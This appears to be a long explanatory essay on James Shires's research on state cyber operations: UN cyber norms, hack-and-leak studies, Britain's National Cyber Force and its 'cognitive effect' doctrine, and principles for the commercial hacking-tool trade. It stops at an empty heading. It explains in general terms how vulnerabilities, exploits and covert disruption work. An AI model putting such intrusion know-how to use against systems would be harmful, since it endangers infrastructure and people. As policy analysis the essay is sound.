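# James Shires on state cyber operations, international norms and AI governance

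## Shires's career and the UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace, to 2022

James Shires researches cybersecurity and international politics, and mostly studies which governments hack, how they justify it, and what limits they might accept. Shires has taught at Leiden University in the Netherlands and worked on cyber policy at Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, and now co-directs the research organisation Virtual Routes. The background to this work is a long argument over the value of voluntary norms, including the eleven for state conduct in cyberspace that a UN expert group drew up in 2015. That argument has since extended to artificial intelligence, because some governments have proposed UN norms for it too.

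Early on, Harvard's Belfer Center recruited Shires, who has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford, to lead a project on whether leaders in the Middle East and North Africa might develop norms for cyberspace. By the summer of 2020 Shires was an assistant professor of cybersecurity governance at Leiden. Shires then became a senior fellow at Chatham House and later, according to RUSI's profile *James Shires*, co-director of the European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative (ECCRI), which Shires had helped to found. ECCRI took the name Virtual Routes in November 2024. Shires is also an editor of the magazine *Binding Hook*.

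### From a flaw to an attack

Suppose an engineer studying the software that a water company uses to run its pumps remotely finds that a badly formed login request lets anyone in. That mistake in the code is a *vulnerability*. It is also a *zero-day*, because the manufacturer does not know about it and so has not issued a patch. The engineer writes a short program, called an *exploit*, that sends the malformed request and takes control of a pump. The engineer could report all this to the manufacturer, but instead sells the exploit to a broker, who sells it to a foreign intelligence agency.

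When the agency uses the exploit to enter the water company's network, it commits an *intrusion*, which means remotely accessing and manipulating a device, system or network without proper authorisation. For a year the agency only copies engineering drawings, which is espionage. Then, in a crisis, it uses the same access to stop the pumps. This is an *offensive cyber operation*, which goes beyond collecting information to disrupt, alter or destroy data or systems, or to shape an adversary's behaviour by doing so.

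Spying and sabotage require much the same break-in, so a water company that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell which one the intruder intends. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham examine this problem between the United States and China in a chapter of *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023), edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets. They conclude that such an ambiguous hacking operation could escalate a crisis without either government intending it.

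### What governments mean by cybersecurity

Shires's first book, *The Politics of Cybersecurity in the Middle East* (2021), starts from the range of meanings given to the word "cybersecurity" in Egypt and the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council. Officials and companies there apply it to conflict between states, spyware aimed at individuals, control over what citizens read and post, and foreign interference through leaks and disinformation. Shires gives the example of Pingme, a messaging app from a research institute with ties to the Saudi government. The institute promoted it in January 2021, when a change in WhatsApp's terms was driving users away. The institute's director praised the app for not using foreign servers, and another local expert praised it for having no back doors that hackers could use. The director's claim was about national control of information and the expert's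 was about intrusion, and neither would reassure a Saudi user who feared arrest for a social media post.

Shires calls this a "moral maneuver", defined in an interview, Universiteit Leiden's *Book* (2022), as "the alteration of value-based and technological claims within an expert field" for strategic gain. Such maneuvers are more likely in a field that attracts attention and money and is hard for outsiders to understand. Cybersecurity is such a field, so a government can describe a policy as cybersecurity when a plainer description would start a political fight. The Pingme episode illustrates the term's several meanings, but it does not show that anyone switched between them on purpose. That claim is harder to support and has to rest on Shires's interviews and fieldwork.

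Shires's other early subject was leaks. Network security specialists tended to study how hackers got in, while media scholars tended to study how leaked material spread. In *Hack-and-Leak Operations*, Shires (2019) argued for treating the hack and the leak as parts of one kind of operation. The main case was the release of Saudi foreign ministry documents by a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army. Shires suggested that this could have been a rehearsal by the Russian actors who later leaked the US Democratic National Committee's emails.

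A year later, in *The Simulation of Scandal*, Shires (2020) studied four leaks in American politics that public accounts had blamed mostly on Gulf states, all of them security partners of the United States. Shires argues that such leakers try to manufacture a scandal so that the public will pass moral judgment on the target. This can backfire if the target persuades the press that the theft is the real outrage. To find out which view prevailed in each case, Shires ran a structured Google search in June 2019, took up to fifty results per case, and sorted the articles by whether the headline stressed the hack or the leaked contents.

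| Target | First leak | Publicly blamed (all denied it) | Leaker posed as activist | Emphasis of headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhad Azima, aviation businessman | October 2016 | UAE or Iran | No | Roughly even |
| Yusuf Al-Otaiba, UAE ambassador in Washington | June 2017 | Qatar or Russia | Yes | Leaked contents |
| Elliott Broidy, Republican lobbyist | March 2018 | Qatar | Yes | Roughly even |
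| Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | January 2019 | Saudi Arabia | No | The hack |

Shires attributed the differences partly to disguise, since an activist persona draws attention to the documents, and partly to the target's response. Al-Otaiba mostly played the emails down. After a tabloid reported the affair, Bezos hired investigators and openly published the same information, and coverage shifted to Saudi spyware. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and Broidy's only partly fits the first. It is also uncertain who was behind some of the leaks. A British judge found in May 2020 that Azima had not proved his opponent's responsibility for the hack, and in a rival account the brother of Bezos's partner supplied the messages. This uncertainty matters less because Shires was measuring what newspapers emphasised. His finding most relevant to rules is that allies, as well as adversaries,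 run such operations, allegedly with help from public relations firms and security companies.

*Cyberspace and Instability* examines the word "stability" much as the first book examined "cybersecurity". NATO, China and India all say they want a stable cyberspace. Chesney and colleagues point out in their introduction that one government may mean avoiding escalation between great powers while another means the survival of its own regime, and that stability for some often means instability for others. The contributors disagree about what promotes stability. Emily Goldman, a strategist at US Cyber Command, argues that restraint in the face of continuous aggression is itself destabilising. A group associated with the Citizen Lab in Toronto argues that measures which states consider stabilising can endanger civil society. One colleague, whom the editors had asked for a feminist chapter, withdrew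 after deciding that the concept was not useful. The editors also find little agreement on what a cyber norm is, let alone on how to enforce one.

### How the UN arrived at eleven norms

The UN has discussed the issue since 1998, when a General Assembly resolution recorded the concern that information technology could undermine international security. After that, the Assembly usually worked through a Group of Governmental Experts, a small panel with members from a limited number of states. Six such groups met between 2003 and 2021, and four of them reached a consensus report. Kastelic (2026) describes the slow progress in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute. The 2010 group noted that states had no shared understanding of norms in this area and recommended that they discuss them. The 2013 group agreed that international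 law applies to states' use of these technologies.

Experts from twenty states, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel, produced the list of norms in 2015. The General Assembly welcomed it without a vote and called on all member states to use it as a guide. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States got the norms it wanted on critical infrastructure.

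From 2018 a sixth expert group, this time of twenty-five states, worked alongside an Open-Ended Working Group that any UN member could join. Both ended in 2021 with consensus reports that reaffirmed the 2015 norms, and the expert group added a commentary on each norm. A second working group continued the discussion until July 2025.

Four of the norms matter most for what follows. Their wording and letters come from the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015).

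- **Critical infrastructure (f).** A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure, or impairs its services to the public, contrary to international law.
- **Supply chains and hacking tools (i).** States should take reasonable steps to keep technology products trustworthy on their way to the user, and should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques.
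- **Vulnerabilities (j).** States should encourage people who find flaws to report them responsibly, and should share information about remedies.
- **Emergency teams (k).** A state should not harm the systems of another state's computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams for attacks.

Under the other seven norms, states should cooperate on security, consider all the evidence before they blame anyone for an incident, and not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. They should also help each other against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, and answer requests for help from other states whose critical infrastructure is attacked.

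The commentary in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) lists hospitals, energy, water, finance and elections as examples of critical infrastructure, but lets each state decide what is critical within its own borders. This leaves considerable room for the kind of manoeuvre Shires had described in the Gulf. The experts went further on vulnerabilities than in 2015, suggesting that states could curb the commercial trade in them and legally protect researchers and penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems.

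### Norms, law and espionage

The norms are non-binding partly because they came from an expert group, which can only make recommendations. The group offered its list to states "for consideration", whereas a treaty would have needed governments to sign and ratify it. The experts also stated that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law permits.

International law, by contrast, binds states. Under the UN Charter they must settle disputes peacefully and refrain from the threat or use of force, and they must not intervene in each other's internal affairs. A state that breaks such an obligation commits an internationally wrongful act, and the injured state can hold it responsible. A state that ignores a voluntary norm faces only criticism, if its conduct is otherwise lawful. But governments have not settled how the law's rules apply to particular cyber operations. The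 2021 group called for more discussion of that question and put its members' national views in a separate compendium.

The norm on critical infrastructure fits awkwardly with international law. It covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a literal reader could say it adds nothing to the law. It is probably more useful politically, because it names a class of targets in advance and gives other governments an agreed text to cite after an attack.

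Some states never thought voluntary norms were enough. Kastelic recounts that early in the second working group, Russia argued that such norms only benefit states with more developed capabilities, and Cuba and Iran questioned the legitimacy of a list that so few countries had written. Canada and others replied that the real problem was states failing to comply with what they had already agreed. The complaint about legitimacy looks weaker after 2021, when a forum open to every UN member had endorsed the same norms. Doubts about the norms' effectiveness are harder to dismiss, though proving who carried out an attack would still be difficult under a treaty.

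The largest gap in the eleven norms is espionage, which none of them mentions. In the water company example, norm (j) bears on the engineer's choice between reporting the flaw and selling it, norm (i) bears on the broker's trade, and norm (f) covers the stopping of the pumps. No norm clearly covers the year of quiet copying before the pumps stopped. The closest is the human rights norm, under which the 2021 group warned against arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance, but that norm concerns people's privacy and would not protect a foreign ministry's files or a utility's drawings. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying either, although lawyers dispute whether some intrusions violate sovereignty. The governments negotiating the norms plausibly left espionage out because they had intelligence services of their own and did not want to restrain them.

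The norms rule out certain targets and effects, but not offensive operations as such. In 2015 the UN experts observed that a number of states were developing cyber capabilities for military purposes, and Britain set up its National Cyber Force in 2020.

Shires had already remarked sceptically in *The Simulation of Scandal* that cyber norms look like constraints but more realistically serve as "guiding lights" for how states can best apply pressure. The intelligence agency in the water company's network, for example, does not break the norm on critical infrastructure as long as it only copies files, yet it keeps the means to break it at short notice. Only its purchase of the exploit is hard to reconcile with the list of norms.

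## 2023: the National Cyber Force and the case for openness about offensive operations

Britain at first said very little about how its National Cyber Force (NCF) carried out offensive cyber operations. On 4 April 2023 the government published a description of the force's methods. In a press release that day, it also named the NCF's commander, James Babbage, for the first time. Babbage had spent nearly thirty years at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

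According to *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), published by the National Cyber Force (NCF), GCHQ contributes intelligence to the force, the Ministry of Defence military planning and its scientific laboratory, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) its skill in recruiting and running agents. The foreign secretary and the defence secretary are jointly accountable for the force. The NCF operates every day against hostile states, terrorists and serious criminals, and supports British troops. Its work includes removing child abuse images from public websites and disrupting attempts to evade sanctions. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), Neil Ashdown calls the NCF "the ultimate fudge", a compromise between institutions that does not even have its own email domain.

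The NCF promises that its operations will be accountable, precise and calibrated. To be accountable, an operation must comply with domestic and international law and with British values. To be precise, it must rest on close knowledge of the target's systems, so that planners can choose its timing and effect. For it to be calibrated, planners must weigh its likely consequences, including escalation, and keep doing so as conditions change. Unlike the UN norm on critical infrastructure, these commitments do not put any particular target off limits, although the government has separately promised "due regard" for the UN norms.

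### The doctrine of cognitive effect

Some NCF operations simply stop something from happening, for example by keeping a terrorist group from publishing a video for a few days. Others try to impair the adversary's judgement, and the NCF calls the thinking behind them the "doctrine of cognitive effect". Suppose a smuggling network buys missile parts and runs its business through a private messaging server and an online stock list. An operation against it might go like this:

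1. The NCF studies the network and works out what its members depend on, in this case the server and the stock list.
2. It gets covert access and makes both work badly. Messages arrive late on the day of a shipment, and some stock figures are wrong. The NCF has found that this often achieves more than a complete shutdown, partly because an adversary can quickly replace a dead system.
3. The smugglers notice the trouble but cannot tell what is causing it. They may blame the software, or each other.
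4. They lose confidence in their information, check everything twice and put off decisions. Their doubts can outlast the interference itself.
5. The NCF or its partners add further pressure, such as another operation, a diplomatic protest or a message showing one smuggler that somebody knows about the shipments.

Ten days after publication, the London defence institute RUSI published *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, a set of reactions from Tim Stevens and five other specialists. One of them, the historian Rory Cormac, thought the doctrine was familiar. Clement Attlee had talked of "pinprick" operations against carefully chosen targets at the start of the Cold War, and in the 1960s Britain ran a programme of covertly exposing information to spread confusion and paranoia.

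Erica Lonergan questioned whether the doctrine works, arguing that it rests on untested and underspecified assumptions about how an ambiguous technical effect leads an adversary to behave as Britain wants. There is also a trade-off between deniability and communication. Smugglers who blame their software for the disruption may buy better software and carry on, because nobody has told them what to stop doing.

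The NCF has only a partial answer. Some of its operations let the target know that somebody is watching, which deals with the communication problem in those cases. On evidence, the NCF concedes that measuring the effect of covert operations is "often very hard". It can tell fairly easily whether a device has stopped working, but less easily whether the failure kept the adversary from its goal. It also says that single operations are not usually decisive. The NCF bases its claim that degrading a system often works better than destroying it on operational experience that outsiders cannot examine.

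The best public evidence comes from a police operation, the National Crime Agency's Operation Cronos against the ransomware group LockBit. Monica Kello and Richard Harknett studied it, also in the collection edited by MacColl and colleagues. The agency disrupted LockBit's systems and tried to destroy the trust between the group and its criminal partners. LockBit never recovered its reputation. Ransomware groups have since become smaller and more cautious, and fewer victims pay. However, Kello and Harknett relied partly on interviews with senior officials who worked on the operation and had reason to think well of it, and payments could have fallen for other reasons. The agency also designed Cronos independently of the NCF's doctrine. Still, the case makes it plausible that distrust can do lasting damage, at least to criminals who depend on strangers. It is weaker evidence about a large state's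 intelligence service, whose staff cannot so easily leave for a rival group.

### Law and oversight

Much of the NCF's work is subject to the same British law as GCHQ's. Operations must fit GCHQ's statutory functions and need warrants or authorisations under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and two later laws on investigatory powers. In armed conflict, the law of war also applies. Ministers approve the NCF's activities, an independent commissioner reviews its use of the statutory powers, and a specialist tribunal has jurisdiction over the force. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee provides political oversight. The National Cyber Force calls this system "one of the strongest in the world".

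Dan Lomas, another of the specialists who responded with Stevens, was less sure. Lomas pointed out that the parliamentary committee had been quiet about the NCF and already had plenty to do. The NCF can show outsiders that the committee is entitled to question it, but not that the committee does so. Lomas also asked what would happen when the defence secretary wanted something that got in the way of the foreign secretary's diplomacy. The NCF's nearest answer is that it follows priorities set by the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers. That may settle disputes about general aims, but it is less help when two ministers disagree about a particular operation.

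Pia Hüsch objected on grounds of international law. The NCF promises to obey it, but Britain interprets sovereignty in cyberspace in a way that permits more hacking, and many other states reject that interpretation. If the smugglers rented their server in a third country, Britain might consider it lawful to interfere with the machine, while the host country considered this a violation of its sovereignty. The NCF does not discuss the dispute, and its promise to act lawfully restrains it less than a foreign reader might suppose.

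### Shires on admitting to intrusion

Joe Devanny, who also contributed to the RUSI responses, thought the National Cyber Force (NCF) had set other states a good example but should give more detail on how it applies its principles. Devanny also suggested that it publicise some successes, as the National Crime Agency had done with its operations against cybercrime websites. The NCF had already said: "As a general rule we cannot and do not avow cyber operations". Its reason was that admitting to an operation removes useful ambiguity and helps adversaries improve their defences. This is a good reason to protect techniques and operations still under way. It is less convincing for finished operations against criminals, since publicity was part of the pressure on LockBit in Operation Cronos.

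Secrecy also makes it harder to set rules. Skingsley (2023) argued in *Offensive cyber operations*, a Chatham House paper published that September, that secrecy had held back informed discussion of responsible use. Outsiders had found it hard to learn what individual states thought these operations were good for, or how they managed the risk of escalation.

Shires was not among the six RUSI commentators, but used the NCF's document the following year. *Principles for state approaches to commercial cyber intrusion capabilities* (Shires, 2024) proposes eight principles, mostly about the trade in hacking tools. The fifth is that states should be open about carrying out "unpermissioned" intrusion (intrusion without the permission of the target's user, owner or operator) for military, national security or law enforcement purposes. Shires argues that states cannot usefully discuss "constraints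 on an activity they do not admit to conducting", and thinks the later principles on how states should behave when they hack are worth relatively little without that admission.

The principle requires only a general declaration, and Shires cites the NCF's document as an example. States could also publish their spending, the number of contractors they use or the number of times they use such tools, as far as they can without compromising operations. Britain has gone somewhat beyond the minimum. It has committed £5 billion to the NCF through 2030, according to *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026). Officials say only that operations take place every day, without giving a number.

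Shires cites the same document to make a less flattering point. On 22 March 2024, Chatham House held a workshop on a draft of the principles with companies that develop or use intrusion tools, large technology firms, civil society groups and British government bodies. Some participants instinctively separated responsible state operations from abuse. One said, "You're either breaking the law or you're not." Shires disagrees and wants to prevent the assumption that "responsible" operations lie outside the problem. Shires thinks all unpermissioned intrusion needs extra scrutiny, even when it is lawful and desirable. The footnote to this passage refers to the NCF.

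The participant was partly right, because a warrant does distinguish a police officer from a thief. But governments write the laws under which their own agencies hack, and they disagree about the law on sovereignty. A lawful operation can also depend on a software flaw that the agency has kept secret, and a criminal may find the same flaw and use it against a hospital.

Other participants doubted that states would ever provide data on espionage, as opposed to military or police hacking. This is probably the most serious practical objection to the principle. The UN norms also omit espionage, and the NCF's document is mainly about disrupting and influencing adversaries, with little on collecting their secrets. A government could describe its cyber force fully and honestly without revealing anything new about its spying. One participant nevertheless thought that getting states to admit to intrusion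 at all "does feel like a good first step".

Shires accepts that openness can compromise operations, which is why the principle is limited to general declarations. But Shires also suggests that security researchers are less likely to expose the operations of states that give more detail, and cites a 2021 case in which Google's security teams shut down a counterterrorism operation by an American ally. It is hard to see how more detail would have helped there. Google's engineers could not have worked out from annual totals whose hacking they had found, and anything specific enough to identify the state might have ended the operation anyway. In such a case, a private channel between the agency and the company looks more useful than public transparency.

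The British Foreign Office funded Shires's research, though Shires says the paper's views are independent. Because of the funding, a reader might discount the paper's praise for a British document, but would have little reason to discount its criticism.

### British policy in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the government's Strategic Defence Review announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command. In *CyberEM Command*, a Chatham House comment, Joyce Hakmeh described the aim as bringing cyber, electromagnetic and information operations under one structure. Electromagnetic operations include jamming the radio links that control drones. The command has since become the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force.

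Carolyn Swinney, a Royal Air Force officer who wrote about the new body for MacColl and colleagues, explains that it coordinates operations while the NCF still does the hacking. The new body sets the NCF's priorities on behalf of the head of the armed forces, but has no authority over how the NCF governs itself. Swinney thinks this will bring offensive operations into line with military needs, and worries more that officers with a background in protecting networks will make the new force too cautious. The change complicates Lomas's question about who decides, since a military headquarters now has a formal say alongside the two ministers.

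The NCF has begun to fund public debate about its work. In September 2025, it and RUSI launched the UK Cyber Effects Network. The network is aimed particularly at people early in their careers, according to RUSI's *Encouraging New Thinking on Offensive Cyber Operations*. In the 2026 collection, the network's first book, editors MacColl and colleagues write that researchers still face "an almost complete lack of primary evidence" on what the NCF has done.

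Outsiders can at least argue about the NCF's principles, and the contributors disagree on whether these hold Britain back. Charl van der Walt and three co-authors argue that precision, accountability and calibration can strengthen British operations if planners see the contest as one over perceptions as well as machines. Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos suggest that the commitment to responsibility may limit what Britain can do in a war. An NCF official writing as "DW" thinks the principles are still valuable but could become irrelevant or too constraining by the 2030s unless they change. An official can now propose loosening the principles in print, and outsiders can defend them, which they could not do before 2023 because none had been published. This gives some support to Shires's argument for openness.

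Riam Kim-Mcleod, a Cyber Effects Fellow at RUSI, argues for more openness about offensive operations in RUSI's *Licence to Operate* (2026). Kim-Mcleod responds to the objection that operations need secrecy by saying that a government need not disclose each one, but should keep talking to the public, allies and companies about what it does and why. This could make people more resilient to attacks, and if they also accept the risks of offensive operations, the NCF may have more freedom to carry them out. Kim-Mcleod and Shires recommend much the same thing, but their reasons could conflict. Shires wants states to admit to hacking so that they can discuss limits on it, whereas a popular cyber force might use public support to resist those limits.

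In practice the NCF remains secretive about much of its work. Its third commander took over in September 2026, as Martin reported in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* (2026). Officials had still not publicly named the commander when the King opened the NCF's headquarters in Lancashire on 16 November.

Days later General Sir Rob Magowan, who heads the military command that contains the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, was much blunter. When Sky News asked whether the NCF was conducting offensive operations, he replied, "Absolutely—and we've been clear about that." Matthews (2026), in *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, reports this as confirmation of operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, but in the quoted answers Magowan named the four as threats and warned that their own cyber operations would have consequences.

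Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, told Matthews that governments might be speaking more openly to intimidate these adversaries, and that this had long been shown not to work. The NCF had conceded in 2023 that there was limited evidence for cyber operations as a main means of deterrence, and Stevens had written that the threat of punishment by cyber means "doesn't work". Magowan's answer was the sort of plain admission Shires had asked for, but the general used it to threaten adversaries and offered no limits for them to discuss.

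## 2024: eight principles for states that buy and use hacking tools

Many governments now buy their hacking tools. The eight principles that Shires published in October 2024 are mostly about this trade, apart from the fifth, which is about openness. Police forces use commercial tools to track criminals, some governments use them against journalists and opposition politicians, and security firms use some of the same tools to test their clients' defences.

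Officials usually call such tools "dual use", a label Shires finds unhelpful. The term normally distinguishes military from civilian uses, but in this field it also distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate ones, and there is no agreement on which uses are legitimate. When an intelligence agency hacks an activist's phone under its own country's law, the government considers the operation legitimate, while a human rights group considers it malicious.

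There is also disagreement over whether the problem is proliferation or misuse. If it is proliferation, as with nuclear weapons, a broker who sells an exploit to a foreign intelligence agency does harm by giving one more buyer the capability, and governments should try to limit the market's growth. If it is misuse, the sale may be harmless, and it matters more whether the agency targets terrorists or journalists. Governments should then steer the market away from certain uses, whatever its size.

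### Export controls and their critics

The best-known attempt to regulate the trade came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added some of the items needed for "intrusion software" to their control list. Security researchers objected because they often send details of flaws across borders, and a broad rule could turn a bug report to a foreign manufacturer into a controlled export. They were already suspicious because governments, especially the US government, had used export controls to restrict cryptography.

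The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015 and withdrew it after heavy criticism from the industry. The United States got the other members to change the Arrangement's wording in 2017 but didn't adopt matching controls until 2021. The European Union introduced its own version the same year, with a clause that lets states control unlisted items intended for repression or serious human rights violations.

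Governments also tried narrower measures. The United States restricted exports to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, in 2021, barred its agencies from using certain kinds of spyware in 2023, and sanctioned the Intellexa spyware consortium in 2024. Most such measures came from the United States, Europe and their close allies. Shires sees a real possibility that the market will split into a regulated Western part with lower profits and a global part with higher profits and few or no rules. General principles might appeal to governments that would never join American sanctions, though this is more a hope than a finding.

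UN human rights experts wanted to go much further, and in August 2021 called for a moratorium on the sale of "life threatening" surveillance technology. Shires replies that this may not be achievable, because states' demand for military and intelligence capabilities is probably too strong. This prediction about governments does not rebut the experts' moral case. It is also more convincing against a worldwide moratorium than against partial bans, since the United States had already imposed a partial ban on its own agencies.

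### The test of permission

Shires proposes asking whether an intrusion has permission instead of whether it is legitimate. An intrusion is *permissioned* if it has the permission of the user, owner or operator of the device, system or network, and *unpermissioned* if it takes place "without at least one of these permissions". The manufacturer's permission does not count.

When a water company hires specialists to break into its own network, the test is permissioned because the company, as owner and operator, has agreed to it. Spyware on a journalist's phone is unpermissioned because the journalist has not agreed to it. A police hack of a suspect's phone is also unpermissioned, even under a warrant, because the permission came from a judge and not the suspect. Shires avoids the word "authorised" because it blurs this difference. The warrant therefore does not exempt the police from the extra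 scrutiny that Shires wants for all unpermissioned intrusion.

A manufacturer's backdoor shows why Shires does not count the manufacturer's permission. Suppose a phone maker, willingly or because the law requires it, builds in a way for the state to read its customers' messages. If the maker's permission counted, this would fall into the same category as the water company's test. Shires's definition puts it in a different category because the customers have not agreed. Shires sets such backdoors aside for most of the paper, on the grounds that they usually result from legal obligations rather than the market.

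The two halves of the definition can conflict when a device's owner and user are different people. Suppose the water company agrees to a test that includes breaking into its employees' laptops without warning them. The test is permissioned because the owner agreed to it, but also unpermissioned because the users did not. If everyone had to agree, many ordinary security tests would count as unpermissioned, because they are partly meant to catch staff off guard. If any one person's permission were enough, a man who bought his partner's phone could authorize himself to put tracking software on it, yet Shires counts such "stalkerware" as unpermissioned. A legislator would have to specify whose permission counts in which situation.

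Even so, the distinction is useful in practice, because governments that will never agree on which spying is legitimate may still agree that commissioned security tests are good, and can protect those first.

### The workshop and the companion study

Much of the paper's evidence on how the trade works comes from the workshop of 22 March 2024. According to the companion study, RUSI's *State Permissive Behaviours and Commercial Offensive-Cyber Proliferation*, the workshop lasted half a day and had 44 participants, mostly from Britain, the United States and Western Europe. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This probably made them franker, but it also means readers cannot tell whether a remark about the spyware trade came from a seller or a critic.

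Shires wrote the companion study with Gareth Mott and three others. It draws on desk research and the same workshop, and examines how states help the trade spread, for example through lax company law, diplomatic support for exporters and close ties between hacking firms and the defence industry. Because the two studies share a workshop and an author, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

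The British Foreign Office funded the project, and Shires thanks it for "extensive feedback and guidance" during the research. At the time, it was leading its own diplomatic initiative on the subject with France. The principles may still be right, but they are better read as a reasoned proposal than as the results of a study of the market.

### Separating the two markets

Principle 1 is that a state should align its roles in the trade. A government may buy hacking tools, invest in the companies that make them, defend its citizens against them and regulate their sale, through different departments. One of its funds should not invest in a company that one of its departments is investigating. Some conflicts are healthy, such as when the police want to use a tool that the national cybersecurity centre wants to block. Shires proposes that an independent body settle these.

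Many governments already face such a choice when they discover a software flaw, and some have a formal *vulnerabilities equities process* for deciding whether to keep it for their own hacking or tell the manufacturer. Telling the manufacturer leads to a patch, but penetration testers will also add the flaw to their services, and criminals and other states may exploit it on unpatched machines.

Under Principle 2, on which most of the others depend, states should separate the markets for permissioned and unpermissioned intrusion "administratively, legally and technologically". The two markets overlap most at the beginning of the supply chain, where a person who finds a flaw can sell it to a testing firm, a spyware maker or both, often without knowing what the buyer wants it for. The overlap shrinks as products become more elaborate, because no testing firm needs a complete spyware system, but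 it is almost total for simpler tools. For example, Cobalt Strike, a package for penetration testers, is so popular with criminals that police shut down about 600 servers linked to it in 2024.

Under this principle, an agency that both tests and attacks networks would assign the two jobs to separate units and require its contractors to do the same. Shires's good example is Britain, which took care to show that the centre examining Huawei's equipment looked for flaws to fix them. The bad example is China, where leaked files from I-Soon suggest that the company built an "automated penetration testing platform" to hack for Chinese intelligence agencies.

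Several people at the workshop doubted that any of this would work. One said that the markets could be separated only when the tools were used, not when they were sold. Another asked, "Would the customer really tell you what they would use it for?" Shires concedes that fully separating the markets is impractical for most states, and proposes gradual steps. Regulators could look at the contract, since a customer who pays per successful intrusion is probably not commissioning a security test. Sellers could watermark their exploits so that they could recognise them if they turned up elsewhere. One seller had already watermarked an exploit sold to a police agency.

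These replies work better for finished products than for flaws. A watermark identifies a particular piece of code, and only after somebody has passed it on. Knowledge of a flaw can't be watermarked, and a buyer can use it to write a new exploit. Separation is therefore hardest at the start of the supply chain, where Shires finds the most overlap.

Under Principle 3, states should stimulate the permissioned market through education, professional certificates, government contracts and help for departing government hackers who want to work in defence. These measures are meant to make up for the money some people will lose through separation. Some participants thought only hundreds of people worldwide were at the centre of the high-end trade, in which case drawing even a few of them into security testing would matter. Others replied that a less skilled hacker was "three months of study away"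 from joining them, and that heavy controls might drive people to work for other states.

Participants also mentioned companies that sell only to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, "so they can sleep at night", despite the money on offer elsewhere. Shires answers that it is unclear whether such companies do much permissioned work, so the two principles would not greatly change their incentives. His answer is fair, but it also suggests that a bigger market for security testing would have little effect on specialised spyware firms.

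Principles 4 to 7 restrict only unpermissioned intrusion, and Shires argues that they are viable only once the markets have been separated. Otherwise security firms can say, as they did about Wassenaar, that the restrictions will damage the testing that everyone's defences depend on. Shires describes each principle as "logically necessary" for the later ones, which is too strong. Britain published its account of the National Cyber Force in 2023 without first separating any markets, and a government could stop hiring private hackers immediately. The dependence is political rather than logical, and it is strongest for rules such as export controls that apply to the tools themselves.

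### Who may hack, and by what standards

Under Principle 4, states should not engage companies "to independently conduct unpermissioned cyber intrusion on their behalf". The word "independently" means that a company may still sell a government a complete spyware system, train its officers and fix faults, as long as the government's own people operate it. But if the government only hands over a list of names and the company decides how and when to break in, the company is acting independently. Shires prefers this test to asking who launches the intrusion, because companies can contribute in many ways between those two extremes.

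The one exception is for military operations, where a company may act for a state if their relationship meets the standards for governments in the Montreux Document, an international agreement on private military contractors in armed conflict. Shires knows of no equivalent for policing and other national security work, and would reserve those for the state.

One participant predicted that some states would refuse to sign because they like being able to give such tools to outsiders. Others pointed out that Western governments might want private hackers' help in a crisis such as the war in Ukraine. The United States has since moved towards using private hackers without a comparable crisis. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 ordered the creation of a private-sector hacking programme (Chertoff 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption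 Operations*). The programme targets transnational criminals, and the companies will be "subject to the direction and oversight of the Federal Government" (memorandum text in Robles 2026, *Trump admin empowers private US firms to go after transnational cybercriminals*).

Shires's paper came out almost two years earlier and does not discuss the programme. Under its test, the companies would be acting independently if "direction" meant little more than a list of targets, but not if officials controlled how and when they broke in. Even with that control, the programme would fit poorly with Shires's view that hacking for law enforcement belongs to the state.

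Principle 6 connects hacking to wider efforts on corruption, security governance and the rule of law. Officials who should not have spyware may get it through bribery, an agency may use it to pursue exiles, or police may use it to get around the courts. Suppliers should therefore find out which department is buying, not just which country. One participant thought this missed the main problem, that "states themselves are not in compliance with human rights law". Shires largely agrees, and the principle is an attempt to deal with that problem. But it relies partly on suppliers to refuse paying customers, and Shires says elsewhere in the paper that suppliers rarely have an incentive to learn what their products are for.

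Principle 7 sets the UN norms as the minimum standard for offensive operations. For collecting data, Shires uses a 2022 declaration by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, on how governments should obtain data from companies. The declaration is relevant to spyware because hacking a phone and sending a formal request to a phone company are two ways of getting the same messages. Under the declaration, requests need a sound legal basis, a legitimate aim, proper approval and handling, transparency, oversight and a means of redress. Applying these standards partly fills the largest gap in the UN norms, which don't address espionage.

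The comparison fails on enforcement, because a company can check whether a request meets the OECD's standards before handing anything over, but it cannot question a hack that it does not know about. Shires admits this but still thinks that adopting the principles "would prevent many of the high-profile cases" of abuse, which assumes that governments would follow them. In 2022 the European Parliament opened an inquiry into alleged breaches of EU law by governments using Pegasus, and a government willing to break binding law might not follow a declaration.

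Principle 8 applies the standards of Principles 6 and 7 to tools that states build themselves or give to each other. Without it, a government that found the commercial market too restrictive could build its own tools or get them from an ally. Shires calls this principle more speculative than the others and its implementation "far less clear", because outsiders see even less of a state's own laboratories than of the market.

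### The Pall Mall code of practice

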